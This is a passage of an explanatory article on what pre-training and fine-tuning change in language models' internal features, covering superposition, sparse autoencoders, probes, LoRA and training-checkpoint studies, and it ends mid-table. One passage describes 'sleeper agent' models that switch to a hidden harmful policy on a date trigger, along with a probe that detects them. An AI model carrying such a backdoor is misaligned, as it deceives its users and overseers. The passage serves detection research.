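# What pre-training and fine-tuning each do to a language model's internal features

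## What features and activation strengths are, and how a model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of existing text, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Post-training is the whole sequence of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

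Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations that trained networks carry out. Researchers in this field usually describe what pre-training and fine-tuning change inside a network in terms of features and activation strengths. A feature is a property of a text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "this is an insult". Its activation strength measures how strongly it is present at a given token. Both are defined using vectors inside the network.

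### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total, the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

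A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: each of its heads computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. If x is the stream at one position when it enters a layer, then

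x′ = x + Attention(x), and the layer's output is x′ + MLP(x′).

(Attention also depends on the earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.)

The MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron i has two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of the key with the incoming stream measures how well the two match. A nonlinear function σ, which sends negative numbers to zero or close to it, turns the match into the neuron's activation, mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x). The output is then a weighted sum of value vectors:

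MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … = Σ mᵢvᵢ.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The model's stream has 1,024 numbers, and each of its 24 layers has 4,096 MLP neurons, each of which makes a separate addition to the stream.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) interprets each addition by its effect on the next token's scores. The model scores a candidate token w by taking the dot product of the final stream and that token's vector, e_w. If we ignore what later layers do, neuron i changes the score by mᵢ(e_w · vᵢ). The weights fix e_w · vᵢ, while mᵢ varies with the text. A neuron whose value vector points toward the token vectors of insults therefore raises the scores of those insults in proportion to mᵢ.

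### Features as directions

A single number in the residual stream has no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

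Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in general form. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and an activation vector is a sum of the directions of the features present:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ.

The coefficient fᵢ is the activation strength of feature i. Only this last step is linear. The network may compute fᵢ from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way.

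The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively prefer one, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still find a satisfying formal definition elusive. They also distinguish the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions, which is well supported, from the strong claim that all do, which is false for some models. For example, days of the week can lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and one coefficient on one direction cannot specify a position on a circle. Treating features as directions still works well in many cases.

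A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, yet language models appear to represent far more than n properties. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that features occupy directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, measuring along one also picks up a little of every overlapping feature. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

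Elhage and colleagues observed this in a very small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller example to show how sharing affects reading the features back. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, a readout that estimates the first as max(h, 0) and the second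 as max(−h, 0) explains about 95% of the variance of each. The best linear readout explains at most 50%, however rare the features are.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called latents rather than features, since whether they match the model's own features is the thing in doubt. Each latent i has an encoder vector aᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder computes the coefficients, and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

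fᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · x + bᵢ), x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and c is a constant offset. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A small example has three directions in a plane, 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three vectors, all biases are zero, and λ = 0.1. On text A only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, so x = (2, 0). The dot products of x with the three vectors are 2, −1 and −1, so the coefficients are 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

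On text B feature 1 still has strength 2, but feature 2 is present as well, with strength 1. Now x = (1.5, 0.87), the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the coefficients are 1.5, 0 and 0. The SAE misses feature 2 altogether and understates feature 1 by a quarter, although feature 1 has not changed. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss 0.90. (Two dimensions are unusually cramped. In a space of thousands, typical overlaps are far smaller.)

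The penalty by itself also shrinks strengths below their true values. On text A, a coefficient of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss than the true value of 2, so training favours the lower value. Shi and colleagues review later designs that reduce this shrinkage. One applies the penalty only to the decision whether a latent fires, and another drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

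In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the SAE had trained only on text. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and the information an SAE leaves out can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE reduced the quality of its predictions to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

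### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples to read one named concept from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues fitted one on a collection of about 560,000 online comments, labelled toxic or not, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly from GPT-2's last layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that many properties can be read linearly even from randomly initialised networks.

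Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. The experimenter adds the direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, as the model runs, and watches the output. When Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe direction from GPT-2's last layer, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

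In patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour. The two runs can come from versions of one model saved before and after a stage of training, so patching can help locate what fine-tuning changed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) patches between versions at chosen layers and token positions. Laubrock also "stitches" models, joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, to find which layers' weights are responsible for a change.

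### Four quantities that share a name

In this literature, "activation" or "activation strength" can mean any of four numbers. The first is a neuron's value mᵢ, which Lee and colleagues average over 20 generated tokens per prompt. The second is an SAE latent's coefficient. Templeton and colleagues multiply it by the length of the decoder vector, because halving the coefficient and doubling the vector leaves their product unchanged. The third is the projection of the activation vector x on a probe or similar direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits computed as a difference between two group averages. The projection on a persona vector at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply. The fourth is the norm ‖x‖, the length of the whole vector, which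 is not specific to any feature.

These numbers need not change together. We can extend the example of texts A and B with a neuron with key (0.5, 1) and a probe along (0.87, 0.5), a direction at right angles to feature 2.

| Quantity | Formula | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength of feature 1 | f₁ | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron activation | ReLU(k · x) | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Latent coefficient | ReLU(d₁ · x) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
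| Projection on the probe | p · x | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Norm of the vector | ‖x‖ | 2.00 | 1.73 |

Between A and B, the neuron's activation rises, the latent's coefficient falls and the projection stays the same, even though feature 1 is held constant. So a report that some concept "fires more weakly" after fine-tuning means little unless we know which of these three quantities the researchers measured.

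Another difficulty is that doubling the whole vector doubles every projection but hardly changes what the next layer computes, because transformer layers normalise the stream before using it. Templeton and colleagues rescale all activations to a standard average length before training an SAE. Doing this separately for a base model and its fine-tuned version removes any overall growth or shrinkage between the two from the coefficients.

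### The stages of training

Training adjusts the network's weights, including every kᵢ and vᵢ, to raise a score. The stages differ in what the score measures.

- Pre-training rewards a high probability for the token that actually comes next, at every position in the corpus: Σ log P(xₜ | all earlier tokens).
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same formula on example conversations but counts only the tokens of the response, so it rewards reproducing the given answers.
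- Preference optimisation rewards responses that people, or a judge model standing in for them, prefer to others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns this from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model.
- Online reinforcement learning has the current model write its own responses and rewards those that score well. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a mechanical check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running the code.

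The last two overlap because reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises for preferences and does so online, on the model's own samples. A comparison of "preference training" with "task training" can therefore confuse a difference in what the reward measures with a difference in who wrote the training text.

Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. For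 the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to tune the settings.

The order of the stages varies. Olmo 3 goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, and one variant, RL-Zero, skips the first two and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The Swiss model in Xu, Turki and colleagues' *Apertus 1.5* (2026) goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. The two phases also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, so their base model was already trained on the kind of material used in post-training.

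A common claim is that pre-training builds a model's features and fine-tuning only changes how strongly they activate. This seems plausible because pre-training uses so much more data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". Laubrock traces a related view to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, who proposed that a model gains its knowledge during pre-training and that post-training mainly teaches it format and style.

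This may or may not be true of real models. Fine-tuning might change only the strengths fᵢ and leave the directions wᵢ as they were. Or it might also change which texts activate a feature or how later layers use it, or add directions that the base model never used. Training on people's preferences might also change a model differently from training on tasks with checkable answers.

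## What it would mean to build a feature or to reweight one

The claim that fine-tuning only changes how strongly existing features activate grew out of several older, narrower claims. Most of these are about the information a model stores or which of its layers fine-tuning changes, so the evidence for them is only indirect evidence about features.

### From BERT to "shallow edits"

Researchers made the first before-and-after comparisons on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It learns by filling in masked words, and people usually fine-tuned it for one task at a time. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to find the answer to a question in a passage, and to parse grammar. They fitted probes for eight linguistic properties, such as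 parts of speech. Fine-tuning lowered no probe's score by more than three points out of 100, whereas probes on an untrained BERT scored 6 to 41 points lower than on the original. The parsing model had changed from about layer 5 of 12 upward, and the other two had changed mainly in the top layers.

Other studies of BERT reported similar results. *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that fine-tuning changed little before the fifth layer and improved task-specific information after it. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports that fine-tuning pushed apart clusters of points with different labels but largely kept the clusters' relative positions.

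So most of the old information survives, and on many tasks the changes are in the later layers. But these studies probed only for a few chosen properties, so they could easily have missed a new feature. The models also may not have used the information that survived. Merchant and colleagues point to earlier work in which fine-tuned BERT models ignored syntax and relied on shortcuts, although probes could still read the syntax from their activations.

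The best-known version of the idea is that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That is impressive for so little data, but Zhou and colleagues did not examine the model's internal features, and a thousand examples may well be enough to build a few.

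Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, objected that such results show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone, and found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that knowledge can be present in a model without being that easy to extract. They instead measured how much information it takes to adapt a model, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when given the model's weights.

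By this measure, adaptation can be very cheap. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. The shortest good programs mostly consisted of prompts, longer ones contained training examples, and the longest stored weight updates. The prompts are the most telling for our question. A prompt changes no weights, so it cannot build a feature, and whatever it brings out must rest on features that the base model already has. The last gains cost much more, however. One 3-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. (These lengths are upper limits, since nobody can rule out a shorter program.)

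Interpretability researchers then applied the idea to a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from three studies that current fine-tuning methods "primarily make shallow edits" to existing representations and circuits. One study found that fine-tuning enhanced existing circuits, and the other two found that it can hide a capability behind an easily reversed change. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) expects the changes to be limited in scope because fine-tuning uses so much less compute than pre-training, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement.

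Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call the surface view dominant, but they infer that new information overwrites existing features near the output. They compared base and SFT versions of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, a similarity score that ignores rotations of the whole space stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the final layer. The score alone cannot establish overwriting, because it would also fall if a few old features fired much more strongly.

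Supporters of the reweighting view usually qualify it. Zhou and colleagues write that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pre-training, and Sharkey and colleagues call fine-tuning's edits "primarily" shallow. The claim that fine-tuning *only* changes how strongly features fire is stronger than either statement.

### Five kinds of change

As before, write the base model's activation vector on a text t as Σ fᵢ(t)wᵢ, with directions wᵢ and strengths fᵢ(t). A later component computes a number from this vector by multiplying each strength by a readout weight rᵢ:

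output = Σ rᵢfᵢ(t).

Fine-tuning can then make five kinds of change.

- **New direction:** the model adds a term f(t)w along a direction w that the base model did not use.
- **Rotated direction:** wᵢ turns into wᵢ′, but the feature still represents the same property.
- **Changed activation strength:** fᵢ(t) rises or falls on texts where the feature already fired.
- **Changed firing condition:** the feature starts to fire on texts where fᵢ(t) was zero, or stops firing on texts where it was not.
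- **Changed readout:** rᵢ changes, so the same activation has a different effect.

Building a feature means adding a new direction, while reweighting one means changing its strength, firing condition or readout. Rotating an existing direction is neither, and whether the result counts as a new feature depends on the angle. Few people would call a feature new after a turn of two degrees, but after 80 degrees almost nothing of the old direction remains. Taken literally, the common claim allows only changes in strength. The rest of this section uses the more defensible version, which allows all three forms of reweighting.

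A small example shows why it is hard to tell these changes apart. Suppose three features determine the score for complying with a request. Feature 1 is "the user wants instructions", feature 2 is "the subject is dangerous" and feature 3 is "this breaks a rule". On one prompt the base model's strengths are (2, 0.5, 0) and the readout is (1, −1, −1), so the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. After fine-tuning, the score is 0. Here are three possible reasons:

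| What changed | Strengths | Readout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | (2, 0.5, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | 2 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Strengths of features 1 and 2 | (1.25, 1.25, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | 1.25 − 1.25 − 0 = 0 |
| Readout of feature 2 | (2, 0.5, 0) | (1, −4, −1) | 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 |
| Feature 3 fires | (2, 0.5, 1.5) | (1, −1, −1) | 2 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 |

The last row has two possible explanations, and the numbers for this prompt would be the same under either. Fine-tuning changed when feature 3 fires if the base model already used the feature on other prompts, or built the feature if the base model never used that direction.

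More prompts would distinguish between some of these explanations, but not all. Suppose one model makes feature 2 fire four times as strongly on every text, while another leaves the feature's activations unchanged and multiplies its readout by four. The product r₂f₂(t) is then the same in both models on every text, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them, and we would have to look at the activations.

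Even the activations can mislead if the directions have moved. Let the three original directions be at right angles, and let fine-tuning rotate feature 1 by about 35 degrees toward feature 2, so that its direction changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.82, 0.57, 0). The true strengths are still 2 and 0.5. The activation vector, however, is now

2 × (0.82, 0.57, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) ≈ (1.64, 1.64, 0),

and the score is again 0. A researcher who measured along the old directions would report that feature 1 had weakened from 2 to 1.64 and feature 2 had more than tripled. In fact neither strength changed.

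A rotation can look like reweighting if the dictionary is fixed, or like building if the dictionary learns new directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that dictionary methods such as SAEs cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it merely rotated. They therefore advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

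### The claim as four premises

We can now split the claim into four premises, each of which could be false.

1. **Pre-training forms the features that the fine-tuned model needs.** A counterexample would be a feature that matters after fine-tuning and has no counterpart in the base model, even when researchers search with fresh probes and try to produce its effect by steering. Finding the feature in the base model is not quite enough to confirm the premise. Researchers would also have to probe an untrained network for comparison, and a base model like Olmo 3 may owe the feature to instruction data from midtraining rather than to ordinary text.

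2. **The directions of those features survive.** To test this, researchers can apply a probe from the base model to the fine-tuned model, and then fit a new probe there. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the information is still present but has moved. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports both tests on BERT. Fine-tuning strongly affected the top layers, especially when the researchers reused the old probes, and barely changed the lower ones. This counts against the premise for the top layers, though the probes were small neural networks rather than single directions.

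3. **Changes in strength, firing condition or readout account for the new behaviour.** If this is true, undoing those changes in the fine-tuned model should remove the new behaviour, and making the same changes in the base model should produce it. The premise fails if the behaviour survives the first intervention or does not appear after the second.

4. **Nothing important is new.** The evidence against this would be a direction that the base model did not use and whose removal from the fine-tuned model takes away much of the new behaviour. Removing a random direction of the same size should do much less damage. "Important" needs a number here, such as the share of the behavioural change that disappears.

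A difference between two dictionaries does not by itself refute any of these premises. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that appears only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not use that latent, and the base model may still have representations that could steer it toward confessing.

The four premises can also fail separately, so an experiment that confirms one should not count as confirming them all. For example, a model might keep all its old directions and still add an important new one, or it might rotate many directions without gaining anything new.

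### Combinations, triggers and spans

Some changes are hard to classify even with full access to a model. Suppose the base model has one feature for "French" and another for "insult", each either 0 or 1, and fine-tuning teaches it to react to French insults. A neuron can compute

h = ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1),

which is 1 only when both features are present. No readout of the two old features can do the same job. To ignore each feature on its own, it would have to give both a weight of zero, and then it would ignore the pair as well.

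h is a new feature, built by fine-tuning, if the neuron writes its result along an unused direction that later layers read separately. If the neuron writes along an existing "refuse" direction instead, fine-tuning has given the refusal feature a new condition for firing.

It seems better to call a combination of earlier features new when it has its own direction and its own effect. A defender of the common claim might still count it as only a recombination of old features, but by that standard pre-training would build hardly any features either, because every feature above the lowest layers is some combination of earlier ones.

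Giving an old feature a new trigger counts as reweighting, at least at the layer where that feature sits. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follow a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. Researchers took the difference between a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used it as a direction. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance).

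The researchers suggested that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the separation doesn't show that the trigger switches on an old "danger" feature. Even if it does switch one on, the model still has to recognise the trigger. It might use an existing feature for the year 2024, or fine-tuning might have built a detector in an earlier layer. The same behaviour could involve reweighting a feature in one layer and building one in another.

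A third difficulty is that a new direction can be a sum of old ones without being close to any of them. For example, in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a new direction could be the equally weighted sum of 1,000 old directions at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each old direction would be only about 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A search for a close match among the old directions would find none, although the new direction lies entirely within their span, the set of all their weighted sums.

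Checking whether a direction lies outside the span of the base model's features also fails as a test of whether it is new. Under superposition, the feature directions normally span the whole space, so every direction is a weighted sum of old ones and none would count as new. The definition of building therefore has to depend on whether the base model already used the direction. It did if its activations varied along that direction in response to some property of the text and later layers responded to that variation.

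How later layers use features also matters because a new SAE latent may not mean that the model has built a new feature. If fine-tuning makes features 1 and 2 fire together more often, activations will move along the sum of their directions more often, and an SAE may give that sum its own latent. If later layers still read the two features separately, fine-tuning has changed only when they fire.

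### Why small weight changes do not settle the question

Another argument for the common claim is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little, or in so simple a way, that it seems unable to create anything new.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers one needs to train. They set the weights to

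θ = θ₀ + Pφ,

where θ₀ holds the pre-trained weights, φ is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers over all the weights. RoBERTa-Large, a later relative of BERT with 355 million weights, needed only about 200 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases, and about 800 for a larger set of question pairs. Success here meant 90% of the score that ordinary fine-tuning reaches, so if that score were 85%, the target would be 76.5%. In a smaller model that they pre-trained from scratch, the count fell steadily as pre-training continued.

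This is good evidence that pre-training makes later tasks easier to learn. But each of the 200 trainable numbers shifts weights throughout the network, so changing one is not a small edit. The count is the number of values fine-tuning has to set, and a few values may be enough to specify a new feature.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu et al., 2021), restricts the changes in a different way. It freezes each original matrix W and learns an update ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The update's rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the output, is therefore at most r. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On a task of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64.

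Hu and colleagues also checked whether the updates used directions that were already prominent in the original weights. For one update with r = 4, the original matrix had a norm of 0.32 in the update's directions, compared with 0.02 in random directions and 21.67 in its own four strongest directions. The update had a norm of 6.91, so it made directions that the original matrix contained weakly about 20 times stronger. This result fits the reweighting view better than the other evidence from weights does. Still, the strongest directions of a matrix need not be features, and a twentyfold increase might turn a direction that the base model hardly used into one that matters.

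Nor does a rank of one rule out building. Let W be a matrix that copies an input of 1,000 numbers unchanged, and let a and b be vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Add the rank-one update ΔW = baᵀ. For an input z, the output changes from z to

z + (a · z)b.

Inputs at right angles to *a* produce the same output as before, but the input *a* now produces *a* + *b*, where *b* is as long as *a*. If the base model's activations never varied along *b*, and later layers respond to it, fine-tuning has built a feature. Its direction is *b*, and *a* determines when it fires. Yet ΔW is only about 3% as large as W, and the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is 0.9995.

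An update of rank r works in the same way with up to r pairs of vectors. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses this to study image generators, which people often adapt with LoRA to teach them visual concepts from small training sets. Writing the update as Σ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ, where the uⱼ are at right angles to one another and so are the vⱼ, we get

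‖ΔWz‖² = Σ σⱼ²(vⱼ · z)².

The vectors vⱼ determine which inputs the update responds to, and the vectors uⱼ determine what it adds to the output. Neither set has to match features that the base model used. The term "low-rank" describes only the update, and *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) notes that the sum W + ΔW may still have full rank.

In practice, low-rank updates can look more novel than unrestricted ones. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. These are the directions uⱼ and vⱼ from the formula above, but for the whole matrix rather than the update. After LoRA, some of the singular vectors with the largest singular values had low cosine similarity to every original singular vector. The paper calls these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even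 when it matched LoRA's accuracy on a task.

Shrinking the intruder dimensions improved the models' predictions on pre-training text and reduced task performance only slightly. Much of what looked new in the weights therefore contributed little to the new skill. Shuttleworth and colleagues also point out that a vector can be dissimilar to every vector in a set and still be a linear combination of them, a difficulty that also arises with features.

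The kernel view of fine-tuning makes a more theoretical version of the argument. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, a model's output g on a text t is approximately

g(t; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ g(t; θ₀) + ∇g(t; θ₀) · Δ,

where the gradient ∇g lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Pre-training fixes the gradients, and fine-tuning only chooses how to weight them. Theorists call these gradients "features", which makes this sound just like the common claim. But there is one gradient entry for each weight in the model, and these entries are not directions in activation space. In the copying example above, the output depends linearly on the weights, so the kernel approximation is exact. Fine-tuning still added a new direction.

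*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of released models. Across eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, post-training changed almost every weight matrix, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity between base and tuned weights within each layer was about 0.99 or higher. The average change, relative to the size of the original weights, ranged from 0.6% for a Mistral model to 15.6% for the smallest Llama. Versions of Qwen2.5 further pre-trained on code or mathematics had cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75.

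Weight changes of this size could still add many new features. In the copying example, a 15.6% change could contain 24 separate rank-one updates of the kind described above, each adding its own direction at full strength. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay nearly identical, as they did when Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic.

Wang's own checks show that weight similarity is a poor guide to whether two layers function alike. Shuffling the neurons in one layer, along with their connections, left the layer's output unchanged but reduced the cosine similarity of its MLP weights from about 1 to 0.002. In the smallest Llama, the base and tuned versions of the last layer were highly similar, but gradually replacing the tuned weights with the base ones raised the model's prediction loss by as much as 2.76 nats, meaning it gave the correct next token about one-sixteenth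 of its former probability on average.

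## How features form during pre-training

The first premise is that pre-training forms the features a fine-tuned model needs. Researchers test it by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights that developers saved at many points during pre-training. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 with 154 checkpoints for each size. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, so step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the run.

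### Matching features across checkpoints

Researchers who train a new SAE at every checkpoint need a rule for matching latents across dictionaries, because the same feature can be latent 12 in one dictionary and latent 7,031 in the next.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on many checkpoints at once. Each latent i has a single coefficient fᵢ for all checkpoints but a separate direction for each checkpoint θ:

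x̂(θ) = c(θ) + Σ fᵢdᵢ(θ).

If a checkpoint doesn't use the feature, the sparsity penalty shrinks the direction dᵢ(θ) to nearly zero length, so tracking the length across checkpoints shows when the feature appears. As a check, Ge and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each checkpoint to predict when a latent fires. The probe's error fell as the direction grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. But because all checkpoints share the activation fᵢ, the method is poorly suited to detecting changes in what makes a feature fire. A feature that began to fire on different texts would probably show up as two latents, one shrinking and one growing.

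Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also used crosscoders, but on only two or three checkpoints at a time. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs and paired the latents whose activations on 20,000 tokens were most similar, provided their correlation was at least 0.5. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, initialized each SAE with the trained weights of the previous one, so a latent keeps its number but its meaning and direction can change.

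| Study | Models | Checkpoints | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | 32, of which 20 come before step 10,000 | Mainly the middle one |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, BLOOM-1B | Four per model, at most three at a time | The middle one |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-410M | A series from first to last | Mainly layer 4 |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | Seven: step 0, step 1,000 and five later | Four per model |

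### The order in which features appear

Even an untrained network has some features. Its random token vectors give each token its own direction, so a latent can fire on one particular word. Ge and colleagues found that these initial features weaken suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly fade. These initial features make up most of the features in the first two layers. Xu and colleagues also found single-token features from the start, while most other latents fired on what looked like noise.

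The loss falls quickly during the first 1,000 steps, yet few new features form. Ge and colleagues attribute this early progress to the model learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions soon match these simple statistics, and its loss approaches the lowest value possible using them alone.

Most other features begin to form around step 1,000. The simplest ones in Pythia-6.9B, which fire according to the previous token, appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features come later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They fire when a token recurs and help the model predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again. Features that depend on the wider context, such as a variable name that appeared earlier in a program, arise over the same period.

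This progression from simple to complex has many exceptions. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

Bayazit and colleagues looked at features that help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the women are". Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy on such choices. For each latent they estimated how much its removal would hurt the choice at each checkpoint, and then divided by the sum over the three checkpoints. Here are four of the latents:

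| Latent fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
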